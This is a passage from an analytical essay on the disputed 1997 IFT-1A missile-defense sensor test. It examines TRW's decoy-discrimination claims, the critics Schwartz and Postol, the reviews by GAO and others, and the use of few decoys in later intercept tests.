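where v is the closing speed, d the distance by which the sensor will miss the object and R its current distance. On Postol's timeline, R fell from 117 kilometers at the end of TRW's window to 37 kilometers eleven seconds later. The drift would have become about ten times as fast, whatever the value of d. For a kill vehicle on a collision course, d is close to zero and so is the drift.

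But this streaking builds up gradually, so it does not explain why TRW stopped at one particular second. GAO could not confirm that the August 22 analysis had used all the signals free of streaks. The contractors analyzed several more seconds in their April addendum, so they evidently considered at least those usable.

During these additional seconds, the software began to rank one decoy higher, though it still ranked the mock warhead first. Since the addendum did not cover the whole flight either, GAO could not determine whether the rest of the flight contained useful signals or whether another object would have ranked above the mock warhead.

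The contractors had told the program office about the rising rank at a briefing in December 1997. They warned that if the same thing happened in IFT-3, the first planned interception attempt, the software could choose the wrong object. By then, TRW had changed the model that generates the reference data. With the new model's data, the mock warhead gained in importance and the software selected it.

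A change of this kind can reverse a ranking even though the recording stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reference data put a warhead's brightness at 10 units, but the real warhead measures 12 and a decoy measures 10.5. The decoy is the closer match. If engineers revise the model to predict 12, the warhead matches exactly and ranks above the decoy.

The revision may well be correct. Flight tests are supposed to reveal bad predictions so that engineers can fix them. But the flight that prompted the correction cannot be independent evidence that the corrected software works, because the engineers already knew which object was the warhead and what it had looked like. They needed another flight to test the correction, and Boeing's kill vehicle never flew again. IFT-3, in October 1999, used Raytheon's kill vehicle.

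GAO's description does not make clear why the contractors attributed the mock warhead's selection to the new model if it had ranked first all along. They may have meant only that its lead had grown.

In April 1998 the contractors disclosed another change to the reference data, which is easier to defend. TRW had removed the entries for the seconds it left out of the analysis. Those entries had no use without matching signals, so removing them added nothing to whatever advantage the shorter window gave the warhead.

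### What the contractors disclosed, and when

The contractors described the test in four documents over less than eight months. The right-hand column lists problems only where they first appeared in writing.

| Document | Results claimed | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Report of August 13, 1997 | Sensor detected the objects and collected signals; software distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys | None |
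| Report of August 22, 1997 | The same, with "excellent" sensor performance | Warm detectors; noisy power supply; many false alarms; signals lost during the launch vehicle's slow turn |
| Briefing of December 11, 1997 | Fixes complete or under way for most problems | Lower detection rate than expected; inconsistent calibration; low confidence about two objects; one object's rank rising near the end |
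| Addendum of April 1, 1998 | Mock warhead still first over a slightly longer period | Failure of the gap-filling software; use of about one-third of the signals; removal of the matching reference data |

In the body of its August 22 report, Boeing described the warm detectors, the noise and the false alarms, but in the summary it called the sensor's performance excellent and the operation of all its subsystems nominal. Postol quotes a stronger line from the summary: "No anomalies were observed during the flight". When GAO asked Boeing to justify the word "excellent", officials replied that they knew of no other sensor that could have produced any useful data under those conditions. That praise for the sensor's toughness may be deserved, but a reader of the summary would more likely have understood that the sensor had worked properly.

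The contractors also changed their account of the detection rate, reporting in August that the sensor had met the requirement and in December that the rate was lower than expected. Boeing's chief scientist later said that the test had been too short, and its conditions too changeable, to measure the rate accurately.

Program officials told GAO that none of the later disclosures had surprised them, because the contractors had described every problem in meetings in late August 1997. Neither the officials nor the contractors could produce a record of this. The contractors did not disclose the missing two-thirds in writing until the April addendum, which they wrote in response to questions from the program office, its technical support contractor and the Pentagon investigators who were already looking into Schwartz's allegations of fraud.

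GAO criticized the documents' use of undefined words such as "success" and "excellent", which readers could interpret differently, but concluded that the documents together had enabled the officials managing the contract to understand the main results and limitations. That conclusion covers only a small group of readers. The program office's deputy manager said his office had not passed the problems on to others in the Defense Department because it was the office responsible for the contract. The office had judged the problems typical of early tests, easy to correct and not serious enough to undermine the reported success.

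Outside that office, people repeated the claim without its limitations. On April 22, 1998, three weeks after the addendum, Lieutenant General Lester Lyles, who headed the Pentagon's missile-defense organization, testified to an appropriations subcommittee about IFT-1A and the similar test of Raytheon's sensor. In a passage that Postol reproduces, he said the tests had shown that such a sensor could "discriminate and determine what is an actual target and what is not." That September, Boeing's head of national missile defense told a trade newsletter that each sensor had "positively nailed the reentry vehicle". Neither passage mentions that in Boeing's case an engineer had tracked the objects by hand and the analysis had left out most of the signals, though Lyles may not have known this.

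### Schwartz's charges

Schwartz made her first accusation more than a year before the flight. TRW had hired her in September 1995, and she helped evaluate the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, which the company planned to add to its discrimination software. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity by repeatedly correcting a prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

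In the simplest case, K is a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 when the measurement is reliable and close to 0 when it is mostly noise. TRW hoped to use the filter to extract an additional feature from each object's signal.

In February 1996 Schwartz told TRW that tests had shown the filter could not extract the features of various objects. She demanded that the company tell the Pentagon and Rockwell, the contractor whose kill vehicle work later went to Boeing. TRW fired her in March, and she sued in April. She later added the charge that TRW had misrepresented the results of IFT-1A.

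TRW removed the filter from the software in October 1996, saying that the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and memory to run it and that the basic software would perform adequately without it. The filter therefore played no part in the ranking that TRW reported in 1997, so Schwartz could have been right about the filter even if the ranking was sound. In its companion report on her allegations, GAO noted that two groups of reviewers thought the filter could supply extra information, but neither could predict whether it would have improved discrimination.

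The evidence partly supports her charge about the flight. She was right that a decoy rose in rank during seconds that TRW had left out of its August analysis. But the decoy never reached first place in the April addendum, though the addendum also leaves out the seconds that might show whether it did.

TRW responded that she had worked there for only six months and lacked the clearance she needed to see critical data, according to *GAO*, a 2002 Fox News story about the investigation. She had also left before the flight. These are reasons to treat her account with care, but they have little bearing on the rising rank, which the contractors documented themselves.

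TRW also said that GAO had found no fraud and had concluded that the company neither withheld nor manipulated data, which overstates the outcome. GAO found that the contractors had disclosed the main problems to the program office, but it said it could not vouch for the accuracy of TRW's ranking.

### Postol's charges

Postol went further than Schwartz, arguing in 2000 that the recording contained nothing that could identify the warhead and that the contractors and the Pentagon had tampered with the data to hide this. The New York Times carried the two critics' charges on its front page in March and June of that year, according to a news report in the Congressional Record, which FAS reproduces.

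His technical argument starts from the premise that a warhead wobbling regularly as it spins should brighten and dim at a steady rate. A standard way to look for this is to plot the signal's power spectral density, which shows how much of its variation occurs at each frequency. A wobble that repeats every two seconds would appear as a spike at half a cycle per second. Postol examined such plots for nine of the ten objects and found no spike in any. He then created artificial signals from randomly timed pulses, obtained similar curves, and concluded that the differences between the real objects' curves were meaningless.

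The missing spikes are good evidence that the software could not have relied on a steady wobble in this flight. The artificial signals are weaker evidence, because two curves can look alike even if only one comes from a random process.

Postol accepted that brightness, and the ratio of brightness in the two bands, distinguished the warhead from the other objects at some moments. He argued that this was luck, because the brightest object changes as they all tumble. An enemy could also change a warhead's brightness with a different coating. He compared the analysis to rolling dice, discarding every roll except double ones, and then claiming to predict double ones.

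The comparison assumes that the analysts were free to keep whichever moments suited them. TRW's method allows for changing angles, since the software compares each object with a prediction for that moment of the flight. If the prediction is right, a brief difference in brightness is real information. But to make that prediction, the defense has to know which way the warhead will be facing and what its surface is like, and an enemy has good reason to conceal both. So the method might have worked on the test range, where the engineers had built the objects, but failed in a war.

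According to Postol, a chart in the review team's report shows that the analysis restarted with different features at about 1,756 seconds, in the middle of the window. Before the restart, a balloon and one of the replicas scored as more likely to be the warhead than the warhead itself. Soon afterward, the warhead ranked first. If he read the chart correctly, it contradicts the contractors' later statement that the mock warhead had consistently ranked as the most likely target.

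GAO's account of the test does not explain this restart. Given how TRW's software worked, an interruption in the signals could have caused a restart, but it could hardly have caused a change of features. The restart may also explain why Fox News reported that the contractors had analyzed only about 12 seconds of data, since the window ended exactly 12 seconds after the 1,756-second mark.

Postol also charged that someone had removed all the data on a medium-sized balloon that had inflated only partway. In *Collected and Annotated Defense Criminal Investigation Service Documents*, he interpreted letters from the Pentagon's investigators as evidence that the software could not handle an object that had deployed abnormally. He inferred that the balloon had looked too much like the warhead.

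The contractors acknowledged in a December 1997 study that one medium balloon had only partly inflated and was out of position. GAO does not report what happened to its signals. Postol's inference may be right, but it isn't the only explanation. The reference data described a fully inflated balloon in its proper place, so a half-inflated one might not have matched anything on the list. Either explanation would be bad for the defense, because an enemy's balloons can also fail to inflate, and the kill vehicle would still have to distinguish them from the warhead.

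After GAO's reports appeared in 2002, Postol argued instead that the warm sensor had collected no usable data at all. He estimated that the noise in the warhead's signal varied twice as much as the signal itself, and said that without a reliable calibration nobody could have matched the objects to the reference data.

This is hard to reconcile with what he had argued two years earlier. In 2000 he treated the recording as good enough to show that warheads and decoys have no distinguishing features, and concluded that the planned defense had no hope of working in combat. If the recording was worthless, it cannot support that conclusion, because a properly cooled sensor might have found differences that this one missed. Both arguments count against TRW's claim of success, but only the one from 2000, if correct, would also count against later sensors.

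The Pentagon replied in 2002 that the matter was out of date, and its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Rick Lehner, told Fox News that the hardware had not been in the program for more than four years. Raytheon's sensor had a different design and a different way of telling objects apart, so it did not necessarily share the faults of Boeing's. But the Pentagon's reply left open whether the claims officials made in 1997 and 1998 were true at the time.

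### A ranking that nobody repeated

Checking TRW's claim properly would have required starting from the raw recording, developing reference data independently and rerunning the whole analysis. GAO did not do this because it lacked the engineers and computers, and it said it could not attest to the accuracy of TRW's claims. It found that nobody else had independently verified them either. The Pentagon's review team, for instance, had worked from signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed. Subrata Ghoshroy, the lead technical analyst on GAO's team, later dissented from the agency's handling of the case.

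Many accounts of the test are more definite than this. Fox News opened its story by saying GAO had found that the sensor could not distinguish between a warhead and decoys, but GAO never said that. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys* (2019) likewise states that the 1997 and 1998 sensor tests found that the kill vehicle could not distinguish some of the objects from the mock warhead. GAO's published evidence on IFT-1A shows a decoy gaining on the warhead in the last seconds that the contractors analyzed, but not which object would have ranked first if they had analyzed the rest.

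## Who reviewed the 1997 test and what they could see

Between 1997 and 2002, criminal investigators, a support contractor, government scientists, an MIT professor and GAO examined TRW's claim that its software had picked out the mock warhead. How much they could establish depended on who had requested their review and what evidence they received.

| Reviewer | Who asked for the review | Evidence from the flight |
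|---|---|---|
| Nira Schwartz | Justice Department, after she had sued | The contractors' reports |
| Defense Criminal Investigative Service | Justice Department | The contractors' reports and briefings |
| Nichols Research | Program office | Raw signals, which it never ran through the software |
| Phase One Engineering Team | Program office | One-third of the signals, already processed by the contractors |
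| Postol | Nobody | Charts and figures in other people's reports |
| GAO | Three members of Congress | Reports, interviews and some brightness data |

### Insight in place of oversight

The program office was ordinarily responsible for checking the contractors' work, but its deputy manager told GAO that it relied on "insight" rather than oversight. The office had one engineer at Boeing, who could report problems but had no authority to give technical direction. It also paid Nichols Research, an engineering company in Huntsville, Alabama, to attend technical meetings, read test reports and suggest questions for the contractors.

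The office's stated reason was that Boeing and Raytheon were still competing to build the kill vehicle, and officials did not want to help one more than the other. This explains why they avoided giving Boeing advice. It is a weaker reason for not checking a finished result, since an official can ask whether a ranking is correct without telling anyone how to improve it.

The program office relied on Boeing for assurance about TRW's software. Boeing's contract required it to declare that its technical data was complete and accurate "to the best of its knowledge and belief". Boeing officials said this required them only to check that TRW's analysis of the flight looked reasonable, not to verify it. They said that they and the program office trusted TRW's expertise. So in practice, nobody above TRW was responsible for checking whether its ranking was right.

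### A lawsuit on the government's behalf

Schwartz sued in April 1996, a month after TRW fired her. She used the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep a share of any money recovered. The Justice Department reviews every such suit and decides whether to take it over. Army lawyers told GAO that fewer than 10 percent of these cases succeed unless the department takes them over.

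The suit was at first about the Kalman filter. Schwartz amended it several times to cover the discrimination software and the reports on IFT-1A, and Boeing's predecessor on the contract became a defendant too.

Schwartz stood to gain financially if she won her case, but she was also one of the few people outside the program who understood the software and had a reason to read the reports closely. Subrata Ghoshroy, GAO's lead technical analyst on the case, later wrote that Schwartz had studied the two August 1997 reports at the Justice Department's request and noticed that they disagreed. With only the reports, she could show that TRW had changed its analysis between them, but not which version was right or what the software would have done with the signals TRW had left out.

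The Justice Department asked the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, a unit of the Pentagon inspector general's office, to examine Schwartz's charges. She cooperated with it for more than two years. The investigators could question the contractors and compare their documents, and this questioning helped prompt the contractors' April 1998 addendum. But the investigators needed technical experts to judge the software, and both groups that supplied the experts worked for the program office.

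### Nichols had the software and the signals

Nichols had better access to TRW's software than any other reviewer. Its engineers obtained the source code, read it line by line and installed it on their own computer. They repeated 13 of TRW's test cases, with generally consistent results, and added 35 simulated attacks. In December 1997 Nichols reported that the software had met Boeing's requirements in 45 of the 48 cases.

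That score is weak evidence about the 1997 flight. In all 48 cases, Nichols gave the software reference data that exactly matched how the simulated warhead and decoys would look. Nichols also left out the collection of objects released in IFT-1A, because it was more complex than the threat the contractors had to design for, and used simpler simulated attacks instead. It warned that the software sometimes failed to extract one of the features it used, and that in other cases the results improved substantially without that feature.

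Nichols had planned to run the real signals through the software as well. It had the raw recording but told GAO it had lacked the resources to finish. Its engineers estimated the work would take two weeks once they had all the information they needed.

Ghoshroy gave a fuller account of why this never happened. He said Nichols needed reference data adjusted for the unexpectedly warm sensor, but TRW did not supply it despite several requests. In March 2001 two Nichols scientists agreed informally to complete the analysis, probably for no more than $50,000. The program office's deputy manager refused to have it done, though he said GAO was free to hire Nichols itself. A GAO lawyer objected that GAO had no authority to ask the executive branch for extra work, and GAO did not pursue hiring Nichols.

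The missing analysis would have cost about $50,000, while Ghoshroy put the cost of the flight at $100 million. The analysis could have shown how the software ranked the objects during the seconds that TRW left out, which was the center of Schwartz's charge. It would not have settled everything, because Nichols would still have depended on TRW's predictions of how the objects should look.

The lead criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, because it advised the program office. Ghoshroy cited an investigators' memo in which Nichols acknowledged that it had a lot to lose if TRW's technology failed. By Ghoshroy's account, though, Nichols privately complained in March 1998 that Boeing had still not explained "significant differences" between the August reports.

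Limited contact with TRW, the company under review, made Nichols's first assessment of the Kalman filter more independent but less accurate. In 1996 Nichols concluded that the filter was unlikely to improve TRW's software, which seemed to support Schwartz. But the program office was limiting contact with the competing contractors, so Nichols had pieced together the design from several documents. When its engineers could talk to TRW in 1998, they learned that TRW passed the signals through several preliminary filters, while their version used only one. The corrected version performed well against simple threats, although the engineers did not fully understand why the extra filters helped.

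### Five scientists and a third of the signals

The program office asked the Phase One Engineering Team for a second opinion in 1998 because the investigator had doubts about Nichols. The Pentagon's missile-defense organization had set up this advisory group ten years earlier to draw on scientists at federally funded research centers. For this review, the group's director chose two scientists from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation.

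The team wrote its own versions of the important parts of TRW's software rather than running the original. One program extracted two features from each object's signal, and another ranked the objects. The team ran them on the same signals TRW had used, which were about one-third of those collected and which both Boeing and TRW had already processed. The ranking was essentially the same as TRW's.

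This is good evidence that TRW did not invent its ranking. If TRW had reported a ranking that its method could not produce, the team would probably have gotten a different result. But a mistake in the processed signals would have affected both rankings in the same way, and the team could not see the other two-thirds of the recording.

The reference data had the same weakness. It rested on TRW's simulations, and the team received only 200 of the 1,000 results. TRW's engineers said this was probably to save time, and that it lowered confidence in the reference data only from 98 percent to about 96. The smaller number was indeed a minor problem. The error in a prediction averaged over N simulations is roughly

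error ≈ b ± s/√N

where s is the random spread between simulations and b is any error built into the model that generates them. If s is 10 units, the random part is about 0.3 units for 1,000 simulations and 0.7 for 200. But if the model makes every warhead 2 units too bright, b is 2 however many simulations anyone runs. The team needed a second model, built by someone other than TRW, far more than it needed the other 800 results.

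A team member told GAO that using the contractors' data was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw data or using the wrong reference data. Ghoshroy disputed the point about reference data, writing that she had alleged TRW changed it between the two August reports. If he was right, the team assumed the reference data was correct when its review should have tested it.

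The team's January 1999 report was favorable, though it included the warning described earlier about fragile software. The team predicted that the software would find the warhead in IFT-3 if every object deployed as expected. This was a fairly safe prediction, since Boeing's sensor had already observed the planned targets in IFT-1A and its recordings would help TRW prepare the reference data.

Critics questioned the team's independence as well as its evidence. At the request of the members of Congress, GAO consulted officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society, who said a panel on a disputed subject should include both supporters and critics. They considered the team's members "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the program. The program official who had requested the review said he could have appointed a mixed panel but wanted people who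 already understood discrimination in space and could work quickly. He had expected the review to take one or two months, but it took about eight, partly because the investigators raised further questions.

The program office relied on federal rules that require the research centers to be objective and free of conflicts of interest. But Ghoshroy believed that Lincoln Laboratory had a conflict. He had found a letter in which TRW told the Justice Department that its software used concepts developed over many years by Lincoln Laboratory, among others. If TRW was right, two of the five reviewers came from an institution that had helped develop the methods under review. This does not mean they were biased, and Lincoln Laboratory had also reported large errors in the Boeing sensor's measurements, which did not help the contractors. But Congress and the Justice Department should have known about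 the connection when they decided how much weight to give the team's report.

### Why the Justice Department stayed out

In March 1999 the Justice Department decided not to join Schwartz's suit. It relied mainly on the reports by Nichols and the engineering team, but it also considered letters from two Army legal offices.

The Army Space and Missile Defense Command wrote that it did not regard Boeing's bills for TRW's work as false claims. The Command was the contracting agency for the kill vehicle, so it knew the work well but also had an interest in the outcome. It cited Nichols and the engineering team, and added that a research contract of this type requires only a company's "best efforts". Under that standard, which may be sound contract law, the government could owe TRW the money even if the software did not work.

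The second letter, from the Army Legal Services Agency, recommended staying out of the case, citing Schwartz's wishes and conversations with the investigators. The lead investigator told GAO that his team had made no such recommendation, and Justice Department officials agreed that Schwartz had always wanted them to take up the case. Schwartz recalled saying that if the department would not help, it should not hinder her, and thought someone might have misunderstood. The Army agency handled several hundred cases at a time. Its officials remembered little about this one, and the attorney responsible had read neither technical review.

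The Justice Department therefore had less independent advice than it appeared to have. The Command had relied on the two technical reviews, and the Army agency's officials said that the Command's letter had probably influenced their own letter. Neither technical review had used the raw recording to test TRW's claim. The department may have been right that the case was weak, but its decision is not additional evidence about the ranking.

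Schwartz continued her suit without the government. It was over by December 2005. According to Ghoshroy, it was dismissed on national security grounds. The legal basis was almost certainly the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. A court that dismisses a case on this basis does not decide whether the accusation is true.

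### Postol's letter and the dispute over secrecy

Postol began his own analysis after hearing of Schwartz's claims, and in May 2000 he wrote to the White House. He accused the engineering team of faulty work and charged that the contractors and the program office had tampered with the data.

Postol did not owe his appointment to the program office or need its permission to criticize it, but he lacked the recording and the sensor's specifications. In his 2002 slides, he had to estimate many quantities, including the size and reflectivity of the telescope's mirror. He also did not know the sensor's exact temperature. By his formula, a sensor at 14 kelvin would be about 50 times as noisy as intended and one at 15 kelvin about 200 times, so an error of one kelvin would change the answer fourfold. He was well placed to find inconsistencies in other people's reports, but much less able to say precisely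 what the sensor had recorded.

The Pentagon classified his letter after he had sent it. Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked GAO whether the Defense Department was misusing classification to stifle public discussion of missile defense. GAO answered in June 2001 with a separate report titled *DOD Officials Acted in Accordance With Executive Order for Addressing Security Classification Concerns*. The report settled the procedural dispute in the Pentagon's favor, but officials can follow the classification rules and still make it harder for the public to judge a weapon, which was Markey's concern.

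Postol demanded that his university, MIT, investigate the part its Lincoln Laboratory played in the engineering team's review. The demand stalled for years because the Defense Department would not give MIT's investigators the classified material they needed.

### What GAO could and could not check

GAO began work in August 2000 and published two reports on February 28, 2002. One answered Markey's questions about Postol's charges. The other answered questions about Schwartz's charges from Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Howard Berman, the principal sponsors of the 1986 amendments to the False Claims Act.

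GAO had broader access than Postol and no stake in the program. It interviewed the contractors, Nichols, the engineering team, the criminal investigators and both critics, and it hired Utah State University's experts to study the sensor. But it depended on the program office to release documents. On September 14, 2000, it requested documents that included Nichols's evaluations and the engineering team's reply to Postol, and it received them on January 9, 2001. Both reports say that the office's release process significantly slowed the work.

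By agreement with Grassley's and Berman's offices, GAO did not rerun TRW's analysis. It could compare what the contractors had written with what they had told the program office, and test some of their explanations against the brightness data. In this way it found that TRW had stopped its analysis several seconds before any object left the sensor's view. But GAO could not say whether the ranking was correct, and it did not vouch for the reports by Nichols or the engineering team. GAO made no recommendations, and the Defense Department accepted its findings.

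### The analyst who disowned the report

On December 19, 2005, Ghoshroy told Berman in a letter that GAO had misled him and replaced his question with an easier one. In July 2000, Berman had asked whether TRW or anyone else had managed to "falsify or cover up test data, computer algorithm results, or any other relevant information". The published report instead addresses whether the contractors disclosed the test's key results and limitations to the program office.

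The two questions can have different answers, because a company can disclose that it dropped inconvenient data and still have a worthless result. Ghoshroy said a GAO lawyer defended the new question by arguing that a contractor is not liable under the False Claims Act if it tells the government what it has done. The lawyer also worried that Schwartz could use GAO's findings in her pending suit. Those were reasonable legal concerns, but Berman had asked about more than legal liability.

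Ghoshroy wrote that the team had found undeniable evidence of false statements and manipulated data. Much of the evidence he described also appears in GAO's published appendices, including the omitted signals, the changes to the reference data and the description of a malfunctioning sensor as "excellent." He and GAO disagreed mainly about what to call these actions. His term, "manipulation," is stronger and requires some evidence of intent, but the contractors had plausible engineering reasons for at least part of what they did.

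Ghoshroy had a stronger case about the late August 1997 meeting at which the contractors supposedly described every problem. GAO acknowledged that nobody could document the meeting. Ghoshroy said the story came mainly from one Nichols manager, who first placed the meeting between August 13 and 22 and later suggested August 29, but documents showed that the manager met the criminal investigators that day. TRW thought such a meeting might have been in September 1997 or even February 1998.

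Ghoshroy concluded that someone had probably made up the meeting. But his own timeline lists a review of the flight data at Boeing on August 28, recorded in a Nichols trip report. According to the trip report, Boeing declined to answer Nichols's questions and referred the company to the written report of August 22. So the Nichols manager may have remembered a real meeting but been wrong about what the contractors said there. Either way, the claim of full disclosure is doubtful, because the criminal investigators were still waiting for answers in late December and Nichols was still waiting in March.

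The December 11 briefing, where the contractors described the decoy's rising rank, may also have reached fewer people than GAO's reports suggest. Ghoshroy said it was part of a meeting about targets for IFT-3, and that another support contractor, Teledyne Brown, represented the program office. The deputy manager recalled only having seen similar charts. If this is right, the contractors put the warning in writing, but the officials responsible for the software may not have heard it that day.

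Ghoshroy also objected to a late change about the sensor's detection range. GAO's draft had said that Boeing did not meet its requirement, because the requirement included a low rate of false alarms. After a member of Berman's staff pointed out that Boeing had claimed to exceed the requirement, a GAO supervisor pressed Boeing's chief scientist to reconsider his agreement with the draft. In the published version, the scientist says that the test was not a suitable way to measure the range. Ghoshroy saw this as a cover-up, but if the test could not measure the range, Boeing had no basis for its claim either.

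His most alarming charge was that a senior GAO lawyer had told staff to shred documents, if necessary, to clean up the files. GAO's inspector general looked into this and reported no evidence of shredding.

GAO had defended its work before Ghoshroy wrote to Berman. Berman had asked for an independent investigation in April 2002, and David Walker, the head of GAO, turned to the agency's inspector general. She faulted GAO for not formally telling Berman that the question had changed. Walker apologized for this in April 2003 but maintained that the report met GAO's standards and that "no changes to the report are warranted". When Ghoshroy proposed an outside review, Walker replied in June 2004 that three reviews had already addressed his concerns.

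None of the three reviews was fully independent. Walker had appointed the inspector general. Dexter Peach, a former senior GAO official who had a consulting relationship with the agency, spent about a week checking whether she had covered the issues. GAO's quality office, whose head had helped approve the original report, did the third review. According to Ghoshroy, the inspector general and Peach examined procedure but not the technical evidence.

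Most of what is known about these internal reviews comes from Ghoshroy, who was not neutral. He had consented to the report before publication, reluctantly by his own account, and had accepted an award for his work on it. A Pentagon lawyer had questioned his objectivity during the investigation, and by the time he wrote to Berman he was working at MIT, where Postol taught. But he knew the files better than almost anyone, and he cited many documents by date, so an outside investigator could have checked what he said. He called for Walker to appoint an outside review team, with Congress's agreement, and asked GAO to have Nichols finish its analysis of the flight under outside supervision.

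## Intercept tests with few decoys, from 1991 onward

The dispute over the 1997 recording was about which object a kill vehicle would have chosen. An intercept test can show this directly, because the kill vehicle has to pick an object and fly into it. But a hit is evidence that the kill vehicle can recognize the warhead only if one that couldn't would probably have hit something else. In most American intercept tests, even a crude kill vehicle would have chosen correctly, because planners released few decoys and used ones that looked very different from the warhead. They did this fairly openly and for respectable engineering reasons. But people cited the hits as evidence that kill vehicles could tell warheads from decoys, as the Army had done in 1991.

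### A hit on the object in the middle

The Army Science Board (1989), a body of outside advisers, reported that American engineers could not predict the infrared signals even of American targets in space, because nearly every measurement had given anomalous results. The United States had also never seen Soviet decoys that would work against the planned defense, so the defense's developers had to invent the decoys they tested against. The board advised the Pentagon to have someone independent of the developers build the decoys.

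The Army followed the Homing Overlay Experiment with an interceptor called ERIS. In its first interception attempt, on January 28, 1991, the target released balloons on either side of the mock warhead. The kill vehicle destroyed the warhead at an altitude of 270 kilometers, and the Army claimed to have achieved discrimination.

In *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), GAO agreed that the flight had met the goals of its test plan but called the discrimination claim inaccurate. Parsch, whose directory is an enthusiast's reference work and not an official record, writes that engineers had programmed the kill vehicle beforehand to home on the object in the center. This is a likely reason for GAO's finding.

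One way to weigh such a result is to compare how likely it would be with and without the ability in question:

strength of evidence = P(hit on warhead | can recognize it) / P(hit on warhead | cannot recognize it)

A ratio well above 1 supports the claim that the kill vehicle can recognize a warhead, while a ratio of 1 does not support it. If Parsch is right, the ratio for the 1991 test is 1, because two kill vehicles that steered equally well would both have flown at the center object, even if only one could tell a warhead from a balloon.

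The Army set a harder task on March 13, 1992, when the kill vehicle had to choose on its own between the warhead and one balloon. It missed. Parsch writes that the software reportedly identified both objects correctly but detected the target too late for the vehicle to maneuver, partly because of requirements the planners had set for the test. GAO found that the Army had explained this failure accurately. The program then canceled the remaining two ERIS flights.

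GAO found similar exaggeration elsewhere in the program. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran Reagan's missile-defense program, flew seven interceptor tests between January 1990 and March 1992 and called five of them successes. GAO concluded that the organization had inaccurately described some results of four of the seven tests. Officials called a test of a space-based interceptor 90 percent successful after reducing the test's objectives. Program officials disputed most of the findings, according to Aviation Week (1992).

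### From nine objects to two

The national missile defense program of the late 1990s began with more ambitious plans. Its planners meant to release the same nine objects in the first two intercept tests, IFT-3 and IFT-4, as in the sensor tests of 1997 and 1998, but they flew only two. The table combines GAO's count with brightness estimates from *Decoys and Discrimination in Intercept Test IFT-8* (Wright and Gronlund, 2002), a paper by two scientists at the Union of Concerned Scientists.

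| Object | Planned | Flown | Infrared brightness compared with the warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock warhead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium replicas of the warhead | 2 | 0 | No estimate |
| Small replica | 1 | 0 | No estimate |
| Large balloon | 1 | 1 | About 6 times |
| Medium balloons | 2 | 0 | About the same |
| Small balloons | 2 | 0 | One-third to one-half |
| Total | 9 | 2 | |

The estimates come from a chart in the 1999 report by the Pentagon's review team. The figure for the large balloon is a prediction for one infrared band, so the real ratio in flight may have differed. The rocket stage that released the objects was also in view and was about three times as bright as the warhead.

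Program officials told GAO that they cut the decoys on the advice of a panel led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general. The panel thought that hitting a warhead was difficult enough without decoys. In November 1999 it counted only two hits on targets like long-range warheads in space and at least eight failures, according to the Arms Control Association's *National Missile Defense Review Committee Report*. The head of the Pentagon's missile-defense organization testified that the panel had wanted no decoys at all in the first tests, and that his organization kept one so that the tests would require some discrimination between warhead and decoy.

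To illustrate the panel's argument, suppose a kill vehicle has a 60 percent chance of choosing the right object and a 60 percent chance of hitting whatever it chooses. It will hit the warhead in only 36 percent of tests. A program that can afford one or two flights a year would spend much of its money on failures, and some of those would reveal little about the steering.

The program also had a less technical reason to prefer easy targets. It needed two interceptions before a deployment review planned for 2000. The requirement did not include decoys, so each one could make the target harder to hit without earning the program any credit.

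Boeing and TRW wanted fewer decoys too. In December 1997, when Boeing still expected to fly its own kill vehicle in IFT-3, the companies recommended releasing only the warhead, the large balloon and the two small ones. They pointed out that the medium balloons were old and had deployed badly before, that the medium replicas were the easiest objects to misdeploy, and that the small replica had moved unexpectedly in IFT-1A. A program official gave GAO another argument, that discrimination was not a worry at the time because the enemies of concern could build only simple targets.

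Raytheon, whose kill vehicle eventually flew, wanted to keep all nine objects. Its sensor had already viewed that set in 1998, and a smaller set would require changes to its software. The company told the program office it was confident of finding the warhead. One senior program official also objected to reducing the set because she thought the system needed a more complete test.

Postol alleged that the program office had reduced the decoys to hide the sensor's weakness. The timing gives his charge some support, because Boeing and TRW recommended fewer decoys in the same month that they warned the program office their software might choose the wrong object in IFT-3. They proposed to keep only decoys that were clearly brighter or dimmer than the warhead and to drop the medium balloons, which were not.

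The reliability argument doesn't fully account for this choice. When a large balloon failed to inflate properly in July 2000, the program replaced it with a type that deployed more reliably, and it could presumably have done the same for the medium balloons. But Raytheon's position counts against Postol's explanation, because a company that knew its kill vehicle would fail would have had little reason to ask for the harder test. The Welch panel's concern about steering was also well founded, since both attempts that followed IFT-3 failed. GAO reported the officials' explanation and the disagreement among them, but did not establish that anyone had cut the decoys to conceal a weakness.

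### What three hits could rule out

By the end of 2001, the program had hit the warhead in three of five attempts: IFT-3, IFT-6 and IFT-7. In each of these tests, the target released the warhead and one large balloon. IFT-4 failed because of a fault in the kill vehicle's sensor, and IFT-5 failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket.

A kill vehicle that chose at random among n objects, and always hit the one it chose, would hit the warhead k times in a row with probability

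P = (1/n)^k

The chance of picking the warhead at random all three times is 1 in 8 with two objects, and would have been 1 in 729 with the nine objects in the original plan. If the rocket stage counts as another possible target, the chances fall to 1 in 27 and 1 in 1,000. Three hits in the planned tests would therefore have been much stronger evidence against luck than they were in the tests the program flew.

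But a kill vehicle can pick out the warhead without luck if the decoy is much brighter. If the warhead's true brightness were 10 units and the balloon's were 60, a sensor could double the first and cut the second by a third, and the balloon would still look brighter, at 40 units to 20. A kill vehicle that could only reject very bright objects would have hit the warhead in all three tests. The three hits therefore have a ratio of 1, the same as the 1991 test, as evidence that the kill vehicle could handle a decoy resembling the warhead.

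A kill vehicle that relied on brightness alone could have rejected the large and small balloons, but it would have had to guess among the warhead and the two medium balloons. Its chance of hitting the warhead three times in a row would have been 1 in 27, or 1 in 216 if the three replicas also looked like the warhead. Adding seven more large balloons would have brought the total to nine objects without making the choice much harder.

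For the July 2001 test, the program switched to a balloon 1.7 meters across instead of 2.2. If two balloons have the same surface and temperature, their brightness is proportional to the square of their diameter, so the new one would have been about

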